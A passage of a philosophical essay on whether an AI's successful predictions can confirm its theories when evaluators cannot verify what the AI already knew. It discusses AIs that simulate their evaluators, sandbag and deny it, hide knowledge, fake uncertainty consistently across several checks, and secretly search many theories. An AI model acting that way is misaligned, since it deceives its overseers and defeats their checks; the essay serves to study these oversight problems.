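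Even an AI that didn't design its theory to fit known facts could look like a good archer by choosing which predictions to announce. Suppose its theory has 20 testable consequences, only three of which are true, and the AI knows from the literature which three. It can announce those and leave out the other 17. Because it didn't use the three facts to build the theory, White's argument would treat the hits as evidence of good aim, although the AI has in effect shot 20 arrows and shown the judges only the three that hit. The evaluators can prevent this by choosing for themselves which consequences to test.

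### From a reliable predictor to a true theory

Maher reasons that if a method is reliable, the hypotheses it generates are probably true. With an AI, this inference is safe only if the same method produced both the prediction and the theory. If the AI made up T to fit a simulation based on ordinary physics, the success is a reason to trust its simulations but not a reason to trust T, which was produced differently. Barnes argues that a successful prediction supports the predictor's background beliefs, which here are ordinary physics. But the success may not support the full truth of those beliefs. As Douglas and Magnus point out, one can explain it by supposing only that the beliefs give the right observable results, whether or not they are true of things nobody can observe.

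A predictor may also have no explanatory theory. Bode's law, a formula for the sizes of the planets' orbits, correctly predicted the distance of Uranus and the position of the asteroid belt, but nobody knew of any reason why it should hold. In 1846, astronomers discovered Neptune far from where the formula put it. Douglas and Magnus say that people would have been slower to dismiss the formula if it had come from a theory that described a mechanism and made other correct predictions.

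Modern AI systems can make far more successful predictions than Bode's law did, even though they give us no theory that we can read. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained a small neural network to recognise breast cancer in images of lymph nodes from one Dutch hospital. On new slides from that hospital, it scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Pizzochero and Ratti don't count these successes as predictions in the philosophers' sense, because the new slides had the same patterns as the training slides. Some of those patterns came from the way the hospital stained its slides, so a network that relied on the staining would have done just as well.

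They then tested the network on slides from another hospital, which prepared them differently, and it scored 0.94. That is better evidence that the network had learned something about cancer. But most of the images it classified correctly still closely resembled the training images, as measured in the network's internal representation. The images it got wrong were typically almost twice as far from the training images. Pizzochero and Ratti also tested a much larger model, ESM-2, on proteins that entered a database about five years after its training data ended, and most of these were also similar to proteins from before the cutoff. A system may therefore have a good basis for its answer even if it has never seen the particular case.

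They argue that such successes don't require a true picture of the world, because training explains them. They think Einstein's prediction about starlight was different because he chose his theory partly on general principles that didn't come from the data. An AI might do the same, and the evaluators could then test T on a compound about which T disagrees with the AI's other sources. If ordinary physics implies that the compound won't superconduct and T implies that it will, a success can't have come from an accurate simulation based on ordinary physics. But it could have come from an unpublished measurement, and to rule that out, the evaluators would have to know what other information the AI had.

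## The circular argument, premise by premise

The obvious way to find out what other information an AI had is to ask it. The difficulty with asking takes four premises to state:

1. A successful prediction supports the AI's theory only if the prediction was risky for the AI.
2. Whether it was risky for the AI depends on the AI's credences, above all on its baseline credence in the outcome.
3. The evaluators can learn those credences only from what the AI tells them.
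4. The evaluators wanted a risky prediction in the first place because they could not take the AI's word.

It follows that a certificate of riskiness rests on the AI's word, which the test was meant to replace.

Premise 1 is a little too strong. A success still provides some support if prior access is merely possible, so "supports" has to mean "supports as strongly as a surprising success should". Some philosophers would go further and deny that the predictor's state of mind matters at all. Premise 2 assumes that an AI has credences, which some people dispute. Premise 3 fails if behaviour, internal activations, incentives or limits on information can substitute for testimony. Premise 4 looks the safest, since nobody would bother to test a theory they would accept on the AI's word. But evaluators may have different reasons for not taking the AI's word, and whether the circle is vicious depends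 on which reason they have.

### Mistaken or dishonest

Suppose a patient tells her doctor that she has a rare tropical disease and that she read an article about it at breakfast. The doctor doubts the diagnosis but believes that she read the article. Using the second statement to assess the first isn't circular, because patients are often wrong about diagnoses but seldom forget what they read that morning.

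Evaluators may be in the doctor's position. If they doubt the AI's theory only because most new theories of superconductivity are wrong, they can consistently believe the AI's report of how sure it was without believing the theory.

But they may also doubt the theory because they suspect the AI is trying to impress them, or that its training rewarded answers that sounded good. The same suspicion then applies to its report. The Jamaican islanders would have gained nothing by asking Columbus whether he had read about the eclipse somewhere, because a man prepared to deceive them about God would have lied about the almanac too.

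Most evaluators will be somewhere in between, and they can put a number on it. Suppose again that the probability k of prior access, if the theory is false, is 0.1. The evaluators ask the AI whether it had access and it answers no. Assume that an AI without access always answers no, and let d be the probability that an AI with access also answers no. The probability of access, still supposing the theory false, is now

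kd / (kd + 1 − k).

If d is 1, the probability of access is still 0.1, and the evaluators have learned nothing from the question. If d is 0.5, the probability falls to about 0.05. If d is 0.1, it falls to 0.011, which is low enough to give the theory nearly full credit for a prediction with a 5% chance of coming true by luck. For a prediction with a one-in-a-thousand chance, the evaluators would want the probability of access to be perhaps one in ten thousand, which requires d to be below one in a thousand.

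So the circle is vicious only if the evaluators have no way to estimate d except by asking the AI whether it is honest. But it seems they could first test its honesty on easier questions. For example, they could slip a measurement into the AI's reading, ask it to predict the result, and see whether it admits to having seen the figure. If it admits this in 99 of 100 trials, they might conclude that d is about 0.01.

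That conclusion needs an extra assumption. In every trial the evaluators knew the AI had access, because they had arranged it, but in the case they care about they don't know whether it did. An AI that admits to whatever its evaluators could find out, and nothing else, would do just as well in the trials as an honest one.

### Honest agents and evaluation simulators

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this worry as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They describe an AI's situation with a causal influence diagram, a graph with a node for each fact about the environment, each decision the AI makes and the reward it receives. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly influences the second. An arrow into a decision represents information the AI has when it decides.

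In the introductory example, an AI reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. The reports give temperature, rainfall and wind speed but not sunshine. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the diagram has an arrow from sunshine to each one, and the AI can use the measurements to guess whether the sun was out. The developers have no record of sunshine either, so they cannot reward an answer for matching it, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

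The AI also has its own model of the environment, which may differ from the true one. An answer is *truthful* if it gives the actual value of the thing in question. It is *honest* if it gives the value that is most probable by the AI's own model, given what the AI has observed. In symbols, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every other possible value y′,

P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations),

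where P is the AI's own probability. A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time, and who follows them on the one occasion when they are wrong, gives an honest decision that isn't truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that for an agent that is capable enough and has enough information the two properties coincide, which suggests a simple plan. Developers can reward true answers and get honest ones.

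But developers can only reward answers they believe are true. Suppose they train an AI to judge whether code is correct, using a human engineer's verdicts. The AI could learn to say whether the code is correct, or it could learn to say what the engineer would say. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of AI an *evaluation simulator*, which extends the idea of the human simulator to include evaluators that aren't human.

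Theorem 5.1 deals with an engineer whose mistakes the AI can learn to predict. If the engineer always passes code with a certain kind of memory error, an AI that is 99% sure a piece of code contains that error will earn its reward by answering "correct". Friedl and colleagues call an agent *robustly capable* if it chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in every situation under consideration. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. Random mistakes do less damage because the AI can't tell where they will fall. If the engineer mislabels one piece of code in ten with no pattern, the AI's best guess about the label is still its best guess about the code.

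Theorem 5.2 assumes an engineer who makes no mistakes in training but would make some on other code, such as code written to hide a subtle fault. The proof compares a reward function that rewards the answer most likely to be true with one that rewards matching the engineer. The same policies are best under both on the training examples, so an agent pursuing either goal would look perfect there, but the best policies differ on the deceptive code. If the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, it may therefore produce the simulator.

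Both theorems bear on the superconductor case if we let Y be whether the AI had prior access. Suppose the evaluators often ask the AI during training whether it could have worked out a result without its theory, and they regularly underestimate what it can derive. Each time it correctly says it got the result from ordinary physics, they mark the answer wrong. This mistake is learnable, and it teaches a capable AI to say it could not have derived the result. Evaluators who know less than the AI are quite likely to make this mistake.

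### What the theorems leave open

Training is "indifferent" here if, as far as the developers know, it may output either agent. Theorem 5.2 rests mainly on that assumption. If two agents get the same marks and nothing is known to favour one of them, it is unsurprising that training may output the wrong one. Real training methods do favour some solutions over others. For example, neural networks tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, and reporting a belief might be simpler than working out what an engineer would think. The reverse might also be true, which is why Christiano and colleagues took the human simulator seriously.

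The theorem also gives no probability. It rules out certainty that the AI is honest, but evaluators only need d to be small. A training method that produced an evaluation simulator once in a thousand runs would be good enough for most purposes, even though the theorem would apply to it. The proof does establish that the AI's record on checkable questions can't determine d by itself, because both kinds of agent have the same record.

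Friedl and colleagues consider only feedback that depends on the AI's behaviour. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, might offer a way to reward the AI for saying what it believes, but they leave that to future work. They also assume that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables, which may not hold for an AI with a new physical theory.

A more important gap for risky predictions is that the definition of honesty covers an AI's best guesses but not its credences, as Friedl and colleagues point out. An AI with a credence of 0.55 that the compound will superconduct and one with a credence of 0.97 would both honestly answer "it will", and the evaluators would have learned nothing about the risk. The evaluators could instead ask a yes-or-no question about prior access, but they would have to draw a line between a vague hunch and a finished derivation,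 and an honest AI might draw it in a different place.

### Whether honesty carries over

There is some encouraging evidence about how training generalises. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tests a method that trains language models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions. According to a short survey in *Split Personality Training* (2026), the trained models also became more willing to admit to hidden objectives. But the experimenters had written these objectives into the prompt, along with an instruction to keep them secret. *Spilling the Beans* acknowledges that objectives a model picks up in training may behave differently, and that the method works only if the model can put its objective into words. An AI that has never worked out its baseline credence therefore could not report it.

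Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) got more discouraging results in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested several ways of getting true answers out of language models without correct labels for the hard questions. In one method, they trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations, using easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, and then applied it to harder material. When the task was to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones, the classifier scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter model, where 0.5 is chance.

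No method was reliable in every test. Most lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the prompt mentioned that somebody agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning instead.

Canavan and colleagues also mixed maths solutions with claims about what governments ought to do. A good method should have given confident scores to the maths and middling scores to the political claims, which had no definite answer. Every method that didn't use correct labels for these items gave roughly equally confident scores to both. This is a problem for certifying uncertainty, because a method that can't detect the lack of an answer will make an uncertain AI look as if it knew. However, the models date from 2024, and the study did not test methods that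 retrain the whole model.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, try to improve the generalisation itself by attaching to every training example a description of whoever is judging it, including the judge's flaws. After training, they attach a description of an ideal judge, one that did not appear in training. In effect, they accept that the model may learn to simulate its evaluator, and then ask it to simulate a better one.

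In one experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on politically slanted articles, each with a label such as "strong progressive" or "moderate conservative". When they then tested it with the label "unbiased", it treated the two sides of an issue evenly 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. Randomly shuffled labels gave no benefit (49.4%). The original model, which had seen none of the slanted articles, scored 82.0%, so the labels undid a little under half of the damage. Harris and colleagues call the results only directional because the grader was an AI model closely related to the one that wrote the articles.

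The other experiment is closer to the problem of an AI that tells its evaluators what they want to hear. A user gave an answer to a sum of two one-digit numbers, and the model had to say whether it was right. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer always earned 1 point. Wrongly accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 points, depending on how suggestible the judge was, which the label stated as a percentage. That percentage ranged from 33 to 100 in training and was 0 in the test.

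| Training | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The averages for correct labels combine two different outcomes. Harris and colleagues ran the training nine times from different random starting points. Six runs produced a model that responded strongly to the label, and three produced one that kept flattering the user. The researchers could tell them apart because they could do the arithmetic themselves. If evaluators asked nine such models about their prior access, all nine would deny it, and the evaluators would have no answer key to identify the three bad ones.

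The test was also easier than the real problem. Accepting a wrong answer earned a higher reward than rejecting it only when the suggestibility was above about 67%, so half of the training examples already rewarded the truth. Evaluators who can't detect prior access have no such examples. They would also have to give the AI a label such as "this judge knows everything you have read and calculated", which the AI may have good reason to disbelieve. Harris and colleagues raise this objection. They think a model will take such labels seriously to some extent, but say they are uncertain.

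### Showing knowledge and showing ignorance

All these methods aim to get an AI to reveal what it knows. In the usual form of the problem, success is easy to recognise. If an AI guarding a diamond reveals that a thief has swapped the diamond for a copy, the overseers can open the vault and look. An AI can usually prove that it knows something by doing a task that would be very hard without that knowledge.

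Mathematicians have made this precise. Colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match can be extremely hard, but checking a finished colouring only requires looking at each border. As Quanta Magazine's *How Unknowable Math Can Help Hide Secrets* (2026) puts it, "Anyone who actually knows the solution can easily prove it." Handing in a blank map doesn't prove that someone doesn't know the solution, because a person who knows it could do the same.

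Evaluators of a risky prediction hope to find that the AI had no other way to reach the answer, but an AI that had one can behave exactly as if it didn't. It can say it was unsure, hesitate over related questions and get some of them wrong. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* describes models that researchers trained to use a particular piece of knowledge in their work while denying that they had it. It also cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately did badly on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied doing so.

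An AI's "yes, I already knew" is therefore much better evidence than its "no, I didn't". The AI loses credit by admitting it knew, and it can usually support the admission with the derivation or the source. An ignorant AI and a secretive one would both deny it. Better elicitation methods help by lowering d, the chance that an AI with access still denies it, but no single success can settle the matter as opening the vault can. Evaluators need to know how often their methods fail, but they never hear about the failures.

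Cryptographers have found an exception. In *Proofs of Ignorance and Applications to 2-Message Witness Hiding*, Deshpande and Kalai (2018) show that one can sometimes prove lack of knowledge. In their scheme, which works for certain families of puzzles that are hard on average, someone generates a puzzle by a fixed random recipe, together with a proof that they don't know its solution. They can prove this because they have had no chance to learn the solution to a newly generated puzzle, and working it out would take too much computing power. Neither condition carries over to a compound, whose properties are fixed by chemistry, may have been measured by other people, and may be something an AI can simulate. But the scheme does show that ignorance can be proved in principle if one can control where the question comes from.

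### What thermometers had in common with this problem

Scientists have run into similar circles in measurement. To know whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, we need to know the true temperature, and for that we need a thermometer we already trust. The philosopher Hasok Chang calls this the "problem of nomic measurement". NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book of that name, gives it in four steps. We want to measure a quantity X. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y. For that we need a law that gives X as a function of Y. But we can't test the law without already knowing the values of X. If X is the AI's credence and Y is its statements, these steps are very close to premises 2 and 3.

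Thermometer makers marked each instrument at the freezing and boiling points of water and divided the space between into a hundred equal degrees, so all of them agreed at 0 and 100. But when a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26. Their agreement at the fixed points did not show which one was right in between. Evaluators who test an AI on planted answers are in much the same position. They know what the AI should say when they have shown it the result, and perhaps when they ask about a coin that nobody has tossed yet, but an honest AI and an evaluation simulator give the same answers in those cases.

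In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find true temperatures by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. For a mixture calculated to be at 40 degrees, the mercury thermometer came closest, reading 38.6. But the calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at any temperature. John Dalton denied this, and it was hard to see how to settle the question without a reliable thermometer.

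In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault made progress by testing only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, reasoning that any good type must at least do that. Mercury thermometers failed the test. When the air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made with crystal from Choisy-le-Roi read 360.5 and one made with ordinary glass read 354. Two air thermometers containing air at different densities agreed to within about 0.3 degrees. The test required almost no theory of heat, only the principle that a real quantity has a single value in a given situation. It did not prove that air thermometers were correct, as Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* (2026) notes, but it gave a reason to prefer them that didn't depend on knowing the true temperature.

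Comparing different kinds of instrument can help further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the example of someone who uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. The test looks circular because the thermometer works by expansion, but one can calibrate the thermometer against a gas thermometer that keeps the volume constant and measures pressure. Chang and Bas van Fraassen argue more generally that the circle in thermometry was never vicious, because scientists could start with rough standards and use them to build better ones. Instruments may still agree because they share an error. When the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by the shrinkage of clay, critics produced rival scales. The NYU notes quote Chang, who judged each of these as poorly established as Wedgwood's own and wrote, "Their main strength was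 in their agreement with each other."

One might therefore hope to check an AI's statements about its credences against other measures of those credences, and to use each measure to improve the others. The less serious of two problems with this is that Regnault's test assumes there is a single value for the measures to agree on. Baseline credence may not have one, since it can depend on what else one removes along with the theory. Two measurements could then differ without either being faulty.

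The more serious problem is that an AI, unlike a thermometer, can adjust its errors to match across instruments. A mercury thermometer that reads ten degrees too high does so regardless of who is looking at it or what other instruments are on the bench. An AI that stands to gain from appearing uncertain has a reason to make its statements, its bets and its answers to related questions agree. If three checks each miss a concealed piece of knowledge 30% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three miss it less than 3% of the time. But if the AI understands the checks and prepares for them together, they may all fail in the same 30% of cases, and the agreement of the second and third with the first then adds no evidence.

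## Whether riskiness can be judged without the AI's credences

The circular argument begins from the premise that a successful prediction supports an AI's theory only if the prediction was risky for the AI. If that premise is false, evaluators don't need to know what the AI believed, so it hardly matters that they can't trust the AI to tell them. Many philosophers would reject the premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jarrett Leplin complained that a theorist's hopes, knowledge and intentions don't seem to bear on the theory's standing. George Schlesinger likewise held that confirmation depends on what a theory says and what the evidence is, not on when somebody thought of the theory.

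In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes uses "biographicalism" for the view that facts about scientists' lives matter when we assess their theories. He reports a practical objection to it from Michael Gardner, which is that historians often learn only years later, from unpublished papers, what a scientist knew. By then other scientists have already had to decide which theory to work on.

But an example from Barnes suggests that the theorist's biography matters. Someone interviews two financial advisers. Both can explain in detail why prices moved as they did over the past five years, but one gave the explanation before those years began and the other afterwards. Most people would hire the first. Anyone who thinks biography is irrelevant has to explain this preference, ideally by finding a feature of the theory or the test that usually accompanies prediction and that evaluators can check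 without knowing what the theorist was thinking.

### Whether anyone needed the fact

Popper and Lakatos at first counted a fact as novel only if nobody knew it when the theorist proposed the theory. Under that rule, relativity would have earned no credit for explaining Mercury's orbit. In the 1970s Elie Zahar and John Worrall replaced the rule with use-novelty, which counts a fact as novel if the theorist didn't use it to build the theory.

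Use-novelty can be hard to establish even with good records. Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of diffraction, the spreading of light around obstacles, accounted for the bands of light and dark that people had already seen beside the shadow of a straight edge. Mayo (1996) notes in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence* that Worrall thinks this pattern was use-novel, while Ronald Giere thinks it wasn't, because Fresnel refused to consider any theory that got the pattern wrong. They disagree even though Fresnel described in detail how he developed his theory. Evaluators can't expect to do better with an AI that may have kept no record.

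Worrall's later account asks instead whether anyone would *need* the fact to arrive at the theory. Worrall (2006), in *Theory-Confirmation and History*, uses the example of light from a sodium lamp. The wave theory says that this light has some wavelength but doesn't say which. A physicist can find out by passing the light through two narrow slits and measuring the bands that appear on a screen. If the slits are a distance d apart, the screen is a distance D away, and the first bright band is a distance X from the middle of the pattern, the wavelength is

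λ = dX / √(X² + D²).

If d is half a millimetre, D is one metre and X is 1.18 millimetres, the wavelength is about 0.00059 millimetres.

For someone who already accepts the wave theory, this measurement is excellent evidence that sodium light has that wavelength. But it is no reason to accept the theory itself, because a different measurement would have led to a different wavelength. Worrall calls this kind of support conditional. He compares it with Philip Gosse's defence of creationism, which held that God made the rocks with fossil-like patterns already in them. The fossils give people who are already creationists a good reason to adopt Gosse's version, without supporting creationism itself.

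A fact can support the general theory unconditionally in two ways. First, a physicist can use the wavelength found with two slits to predict the bands from a single slit. Second, the fact can follow from the core of the theory with only natural extra assumptions. In 1819 Fresnel submitted his theory for a prize of the French Academy. Poisson, one of the judges, showed that it implied something apparently absurd, a bright spot in the middle of the shadow of a small disc. Arago did the experiment and found the spot.

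Nobody had needed either the spot or the straight-edge pattern to determine any part of the theory, so on Worrall's account the familiar pattern supported the theory in the same way as the astonishing spot. He argues that the judges gave the pattern more weight than the spot. Fresnel had made 125 measurements of the pattern's bands, and the theory was right to within a hundredth of a millimetre in 115 of them.

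If Worrall is right, evaluators can ignore what the AI knew. Suppose again that the AI's theory T of superconductivity implies E, that a new compound will superconduct at a certain temperature. If T contains a constant that only this temperature could fix, E supports T conditionally, whatever the AI says about where it got the constant. If T gives the temperature without any such constant, E supports T unconditionally, even if the AI had read the measurement in an obscure thesis.

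The AI would gain nothing by hiding its sources. Worrall imagines a scientist who correctly guesses the wavelength of sodium light without any data. Her theory is the same as that of a colleague who measured the wavelength, and it has the same support, because the wave theory gives no reason for that value. The same is true of an AI that looked up a constant and claimed to have guessed it.

Leplin's own proposal is similar. He counted a result as novel only if someone could reconstruct the reasoning from independently supported assumptions to the theory without citing the result. An AI could supply such a reconstruction, and evaluators who can follow it needn't believe that the AI reasoned that way. But they would have to check that the assumptions don't already contain the result.

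### Adjustable parts that evaluators can't see

Constants are easy to spot in an equation, but a theory without any can still leave a lot of room for adjustment. Its author may have chosen whether a quantity is squared or cubed, or whether a certain interaction counts. Ten yes-or-no choices produce 1,024 versions of the theory, and an AI that knew the result could pick the version that fits. Physicists who know the field well can often tell which choices had a reason behind them, but they may not be able to when the theory is unlike any they have seen.

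Evaluators could have the same trouble judging which extra assumptions are natural. Worrall says that Copernicus's theory genuinely predicts that Mars will sometimes appear to move backwards, because the faster Earth periodically overtakes it. But he admits that the theory doesn't strictly imply this, because somebody could add a motion of Mars that begins whenever Earth overtakes it and exactly cancels the effect. Astronomers can see at once that this is contrived. If only an AI fully understands a theory, evaluators might not be able to tell contrived assumptions from natural ones.

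It would help to test whether a general theory can be made to fit every possible outcome of an experiment. If it can, Schurz argues, no outcome can confirm it (reported in Votsis, Fahrbach and Schurz, *Introduction*, 2014). Our credence before the experiment should be the average of the credences we would have after each outcome, weighted by how probable the outcomes are, so the outcomes can't all raise our credence.

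Evaluators could therefore give the core of T to other AI systems and ask for a version that predicts the compound won't superconduct. If one finds a version that is just as natural, E does little to support the core. If none does, the evaluators have learned less, since all the systems may have missed it. Either way, the evaluators don't have to rely on the word of the AI that proposed the theory.

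Votsis, in *Objectivity in Confirmation*, suggests looking at another feature of the theory itself, which is whether its parts belong together. If they do, he sees nothing wrong with a hypothesis constructed after the fact. If they don't, evidence for one part doesn't support the others. A theory that combined a new account of electrons with a separate claim about one compound would fail this test, however the AI came up with it. Evaluators would still have to understand T well enough to see which of its parts are unconnected.

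### How the AI chose its theory

Within 24 hours of the World Trade Center bombing in February 1993, nineteen callers claimed responsibility. Few people gave the claims much weight, since the callers could have heard about the explosion on the news. Less than a week later, investigators used a number on a piece of the chassis of the van that carried the bomb to identify the man who had rented it. Their hypothesis was well supported, even though they, like the callers, had started from evidence they already had.

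Mayo uses the case to argue that severity matters, not novelty. A test is severe if it would very probably have produced a worse fit had the hypothesis been false. People can claim a bombing after hearing about it whether or not they did it, but an identification number will rarely lead to the wrong van.

Giere objected that a hypothesis built to fit the facts is bound to pass. Mayo replies that we should worry only if a *false* hypothesis is bound to pass. Suppose a teacher averages her class's SAT scores and gets 1,121. Her hypothesis that the class average is 1,121 was certain to fit the scores, because she calculated it from them. But unless she made an arithmetic mistake, it couldn't have fitted them and been false, so it has passed the most severe test possible.

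The 1919 eclipse is a less trivial case. The astronomers used their eclipse photographs both to measure how far the stars had shifted and to correct for changes of focus and for the way they had clamped the plates together. In that sense they used the same data twice. But at Sobral in Brazil they measured a shift of 1.98 seconds of arc, with a standard error of 0.18, while Newtonian physics allowed at most 0.87. A result more than six standard errors away would have been extremely improbable if the Newtonian figure had been right.

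Severity is a property of the test procedure, and in Mayo's words "psyches have nothing to do with it". The evaluators therefore don't need the AI's credences to judge severity. A measurement could be a severe test of T even if the AI already had that measurement and used it to build T.

However, the procedure includes how someone chose the hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many experiences in infancy, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail-biting. It found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons, some were likely to arise by chance. Mayo doesn't think a hypothesis passes a severe test if researchers pick it from such results afterwards.

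An AI with prior access could do something similar with theories, by drafting many and keeping one that fits the result it knows. Suppose each false theory has a 5% chance of giving the right temperature for the compound. If the AI proposes a single theory without knowing the temperature, the severity of the test is 0.95. If it knows the temperature and tries 100 independent false theories, the severity is less than 0.01, although the evaluators could receive the same theory and result in both cases. *Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction* (2020) draws the general lesson from Popper that we have to look beyond the hypothesis and the data to catch poor tests and ad hoc hypotheses.

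On Mayo's account, evaluators therefore need to know what the AI did rather than what it believed. This is an improvement because a search can leave drafts, calculations and a list of opened files, which evaluators can inspect without asking the AI what it believed. But an AI may do much of its searching without writing anything down, and its training may also have done some of the searching by favouring ideas that fitted results in the training data. The evaluators would then have to guess how many theories it had tried.

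Worrall also doubts that the class average tells us much about real theories. T covers every superconductor, and nobody can list all the ways it might be false and calculate how often a search would miss them. Mayo answers that we often need to know only whether severity is very high or very low. That may be enough for the van and the eclipse, where people understood how errors could arise, but it is less reassuring when the AI understands the possible errors better than its evaluators do.

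### Rivals that only the AI knows

Alan Musgrave proposed in 1974 that a fact supports a new theory if the theory's best current rival doesn't also predict it. This rule doesn't depend on what the theorist knew. Worrall objects that, under this rule, a fact can stop supporting a theory even though neither has changed. The precession of the equinoxes, a slow change caused by the wobble of the Earth's axis, would have supported Newton's theory in 1900 but stopped supporting it once Einstein had a rival theory that also accounted for it. Barnes objects instead that the rule is trivial, because a fact obviously supports a theory more strongly if no other plausible theory explains it.

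A trivial rule can still help evaluators choose between T and ordinary physics, and Worrall agrees that a fact two theories explain equally well can't help us choose between them. But evaluators can compare T only with the rivals they know about, and the islanders in Jamaica didn't know about the almanac. Similarly, an AI might have worked out an unpublished correction to the standard theory of superconductors that predicts E as well as T does. E would then look like strong evidence for T to the evaluators, but the AI would know that E doesn't favour T over the correction.

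Other AI systems could look for a way to explain E without T, and a good rival explanation would count no matter which system found it. But if the AI under test is much more capable than the others, their failure to find a rival is weak evidence that it doesn't have one. It might even have a rival that no evaluator could understand.

### Relying on the AI's judgement

Barnes thinks novelty depends on the basis on which a theorist endorses a theory, not on how the theorist built it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he counts a fact as novel for a theorist who publicly gives the theory a high enough probability without relying on observations that support the fact. He calls this endorsement novelty.

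In Barnes's example, an evaluator called Eva hears from Peter, who endorses a theory without such observations, and from Alex, who endorses it relying on them. Peter's endorsement suggests to Eva that he has other reasons for believing the theory. When the prediction comes true, she has evidence that those reasons are good. Barnes shows that, if Peter and Alex are otherwise as alike as possible, Eva should be more confident of the theory after hearing from Peter.

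This explains why people prefer the financial adviser who spoke first. It also helps evaluators who can't follow the theory themselves, because they can treat the AI's confidence as evidence, as they might a respected colleague's. But Eva has to know whether she is dealing with Alex or Peter. If Alex can pass for Peter, she needs to find out what his endorsement is based on, and with an AI this makes the reasoning circular again.

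Barnes allows that some endorsers may announce probabilities that don't fit their evidence and background beliefs, and thinks Eva may prefer predictions partly to protect herself from them. Predictions don't give her that protection if an AI can secretly look up the result first. An AI could also satisfy the definition, read literally, by simulating the compound with ordinary physics, since it wouldn't have observed anything about the compound. Eva might then attribute the success to the AI's reasons for T when it came from the simulation.

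### Whether prediction has any advantage at all

Some philosophers think that prediction has no special value. John Maynard Keynes wrote that its peculiar virtue "is altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other ground for it, that this ground makes the hypothesis more credible, and that a mere guess is no more credible for having been made before the data were seen.

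Colin Howson put the point in terms of probabilities. Suppose evaluators give each of two theories a credence of 0.2. The first predicts a certain measurement outright, while the second has a constant with 20 equally likely values, one of which gives the right measurement. The version of the second theory with that value therefore starts with a credence of 0.01. After the measurement, both theories fit the result, but the first is 20 times as probable as the adjusted version of the second. The evaluators can work this out from the theories alone.

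Even the indirect advantages of prediction may be small overall. People who fit theories to known data may fit them too closely or hunt through the data for chance patterns. But prediction has the risk of fraud that Dellsén describes, and it isn't obvious which danger is greater. If the two roughly cancel out, evaluators have no general reason to prefer predictions. That wouldn't settle how to treat a particular AI, though, because evaluators may have good reason to think it could search through far more theories than a human scientist.

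Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober show when the way a theory was built can matter. In their example, Penny Predictor builds a theory from part of the data and predicts the rest accurately, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. Annie may have overfitted the data, matching random errors as well as the real pattern. But if we can see both theories, we can weigh how closely each fits the data against how many adjustable parameters it has, and how Penny and Annie worked makes no further difference. If we can't see the theories, Penny's success is a reason to expect her theory to do better than Annie's in future.

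The same distinction applies to the superconductor. Suppose the evaluators can read T, and the AI's choice of T tells them nothing about its merits they can't see for themselves. As before, their credence in T on its merits is 0.10, and the compound has a 5% chance of superconducting if T is false. Their credence rises to 0.69 when they make the compound and it superconducts, if they are sure the AI had no access, or as soon as they hear the prediction, if they are sure it did. Since they reach the same credence either way, Leplin is right about a fully transparent theory, and the circle does no harm.

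Suppose they can't follow T at all, and give it a credence of 0.10 only because one in ten of the AI's past theories has turned out to be true. How much a success raises their credence then depends entirely on whether the AI had access. If it didn't, a success again raises their credence to 0.69. If it did, it would have offered a theory that fitted the result whether or not the theory was true, so the success leaves their credence at 0.10.

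Most theories will fall in between, because evaluators can follow every line of a theory and still miss what is wrong with it. Peter Lipton argued that scientists who fudge a theory to fit a known fact may not notice that the fit is forced, so knowing that they fitted it is a reason to suspect a fudge. An AI could take advantage of what evaluators miss. Suppose the evaluators would overlook the flaw in one of every 100 false theories. If the AI drafts 1,000 false theories that all fit a result it already knows, about ten will pass the test and also look sound to the evaluators. An AI without access to the result could also find ten false theories that looked sound, but if each had a 5% chance of predicting the result, the experiment would show the one it announced to be false 19 times out of 20.

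## Inferring the AI's credences from its behaviour

Evaluators who can't fully judge a theory have to find out whether the AI had another way of reaching its prediction. They can look at its behaviour instead of relying on what it says. If a man says he has no idea which horse will win but bets a month's wages on one, the bet is better evidence of what he thinks. For this reason, psychologists and economists often use bets and payments to measure people's credences. With an AI, we first have to ask whether it has any credences that its choices could reveal.

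### Whether there is anything to infer

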